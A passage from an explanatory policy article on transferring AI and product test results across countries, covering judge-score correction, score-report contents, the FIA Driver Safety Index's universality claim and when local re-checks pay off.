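Researchers can correct for this if people who know the language grade a sample of the same answers. If $m$ is the measured score, $s$ the share of acceptable answers that the judge approves and $f$ the share of unacceptable ones that it approves, the true share of acceptable answers is

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

For Malay, this gives (0.785 − 0.20) ÷ (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.9, the same as in English. The correction depends on the human graders being right. If they disagree about what counts as acceptable, the institutes first have to agree on a definition.

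The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). It has also run joint tests of AI agents. These exercises check whether testers in different countries agree, much as two driving examiners might mark the same drive, but none obliges one country to accept another's result.

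### What a score report should contain

A receiving authority cannot judge whether a result applies without knowing how it was produced. The cases above suggest seven things to report.

| What to report | What it should specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability tested, and the use for which the evidence is sufficient | A result for a car with a supervising driver does not apply to a driverless one |
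| Place | The roads, weather, population or legal system | Tests on flat Dutch roads say little about overtaking on Finnish hills |
| Language | The language of the questions, instructions and grading | An automatic judge may be less accurate in Malay than in English |
| Date and version | When the test took place, and on which exam, drug formulation or software release | Waymo's recall covered only software released between certain dates |
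| Conditions | Who took part, what help they had and how much time | Professional test drivers may supervise a car better than its owners do |
| Scores by part | Separate results, with numbers of trials and ranges of uncertainty | Good motorway driving can hide failures near school buses |
| Local check | What somebody tested again in the new place, and what they found | Without it, nobody knows whether the differences matter |

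Scores for each part of a test are probably the most useful detail to provide, and the easiest, since testers usually need them to calculate the total. A new authority can use them to apply its own weights and pass marks. Suppose a driving system handles 99.9% of ordinary junctions and 95% of stopped school buses correctly. If one encounter in 1,000 is with a school bus, its overall score is about 99.9%. A city where one encounter in 20 is with a school bus could calculate that the system would score about 99.7% there. It could also decide that 95% is unacceptable for school buses, however rare they are.

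Detailed test reports may reveal trade secrets, and published exam questions can end up in an AI model's training data. But a tester can publish the number of trials and failures in each category without publishing the questions or the software. If even those numbers are too sensitive, authorities could share the details with each other in confidence, although the public would still have to trust the authorities.

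### One driver score for every country

The FIA goes much further than the authorities above. Its Driver Safety Index uses AI to estimate risk from how vehicles move, and the federation offers it for comparing drivers across countries, regions and industries. According to FIA (2026), the score "means the same thing in different markets, sectors, and vehicle types". If so, a company could compare its drivers in Poland and Brazil without a local check.

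The FIA cites a validation by the AI specialist Anders Arpteg. Greater Than, which supplies the index's technology, commissioned the validation, and the FIA describes it as independent of both organisations. Arpteg used separate data for training and validation and compared the scores with real crashes in several parts of the world. He found strong correlations, especially with fatal and serious crashes. The model also identified late nights at weekends as risky without being given the time or date.

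Using crash outcomes is a strength, since few driving tests have such evidence behind them. But the FIA's announcement gives no correlations, crash counts or list of countries, so readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is or where it applies.

Even a perfect correlation in every country would not prove the claim. Suppose a higher score means more risk, and the crash rates per million kilometres are as follows.

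| Score | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 6 |
| 60 | 3 | 9 |
| 80 | 4 | 12 |

The score ranks drivers correctly within each country, with a perfect correlation in both. But a driver who scores 40 in country B has a higher crash rate than one who scores 80 in country A. A manager who wanted to prevent the most crashes and compared the two scores directly would send the wrong driver for training.

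The FIA could reply that B's roads are more dangerous and that the index is meant to isolate the driver's contribution. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is different from the risk of a crash. It is also hard to separate from the effect of road conditions, because a sensible driver brakes more often in chaotic traffic. The late-night result is ambiguous in the same way, since the model may have detected either riskier driving or the faster, smoother movement possible on empty roads.

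A better test would be to leave one country out of the training data and check whether drivers there crashed as often as drivers with the same score elsewhere. The FIA could publish the results for each country, adjusted for distance and type of road. Matching crash rates would be good evidence for a universal score. If the rates differed but the scores still ranked each country's drivers correctly by crash risk, the index would still be useful for comparing drivers within a country.

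### The cost of checking again

Local checks can do harm if they delay something useful. Traficom sees significant potential for Tesla's system to reduce accidents caused by human error, so each month of delay might lead to more deaths. Repeating a large drug trial would mean giving some patients a placebo to answer a question that researchers may already have answered. If all 27 EU countries repeated RDW's 3,000 hours of testing, they would spend 81,000 hours and probably get much the same result each time.

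A simple calculation can help to choose between accepting a result, checking part of it and repeating everything. Let $p$ be the chance that the foreign result is seriously misleading in the new place, $q$ the chance that the check would reveal this, and $L$ the loss it would prevent. A check that costs $C$, including any cost of delay, is worthwhile if

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign safety result is misleading, and that relying on it would then cost €20 million. A full repeat of the tests costs €3 million and would find 90% of serious problems. A targeted check costs €300,000 and would find 70%. The full repeat has an expected benefit of €1.8 million, less than its cost. The targeted check has an expected benefit of €1.4 million, nearly five times its cost. The full repeat becomes the better choice only if the possible loss exceeds €135 million,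 the point at which finding another 20% of problems is worth the extra €2.7 million.

The hardest number to estimate is $q$, because a targeted check finds only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to look for. Finnish authorities knew that their roads were icy, but someone designing a test for Austin might not have thought to include a car that stops for a bus and then asks a remote assistant for advice. Monitoring after approval is therefore part of the check, and the authority needs to decide beforehand who will collect the data and what would make it withdraw its acceptance.

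The possible loss can also be larger than the current number of users suggests. Only about 6,500 cars in Finland could use Tesla's system in June 2026, roughly 0.24% of the country's passenger cars in use. But Traficom points out that if the EU authorises the exemption, the EU will have to adapt its rules, and that other manufacturers will be able to use the same technology after about two years.
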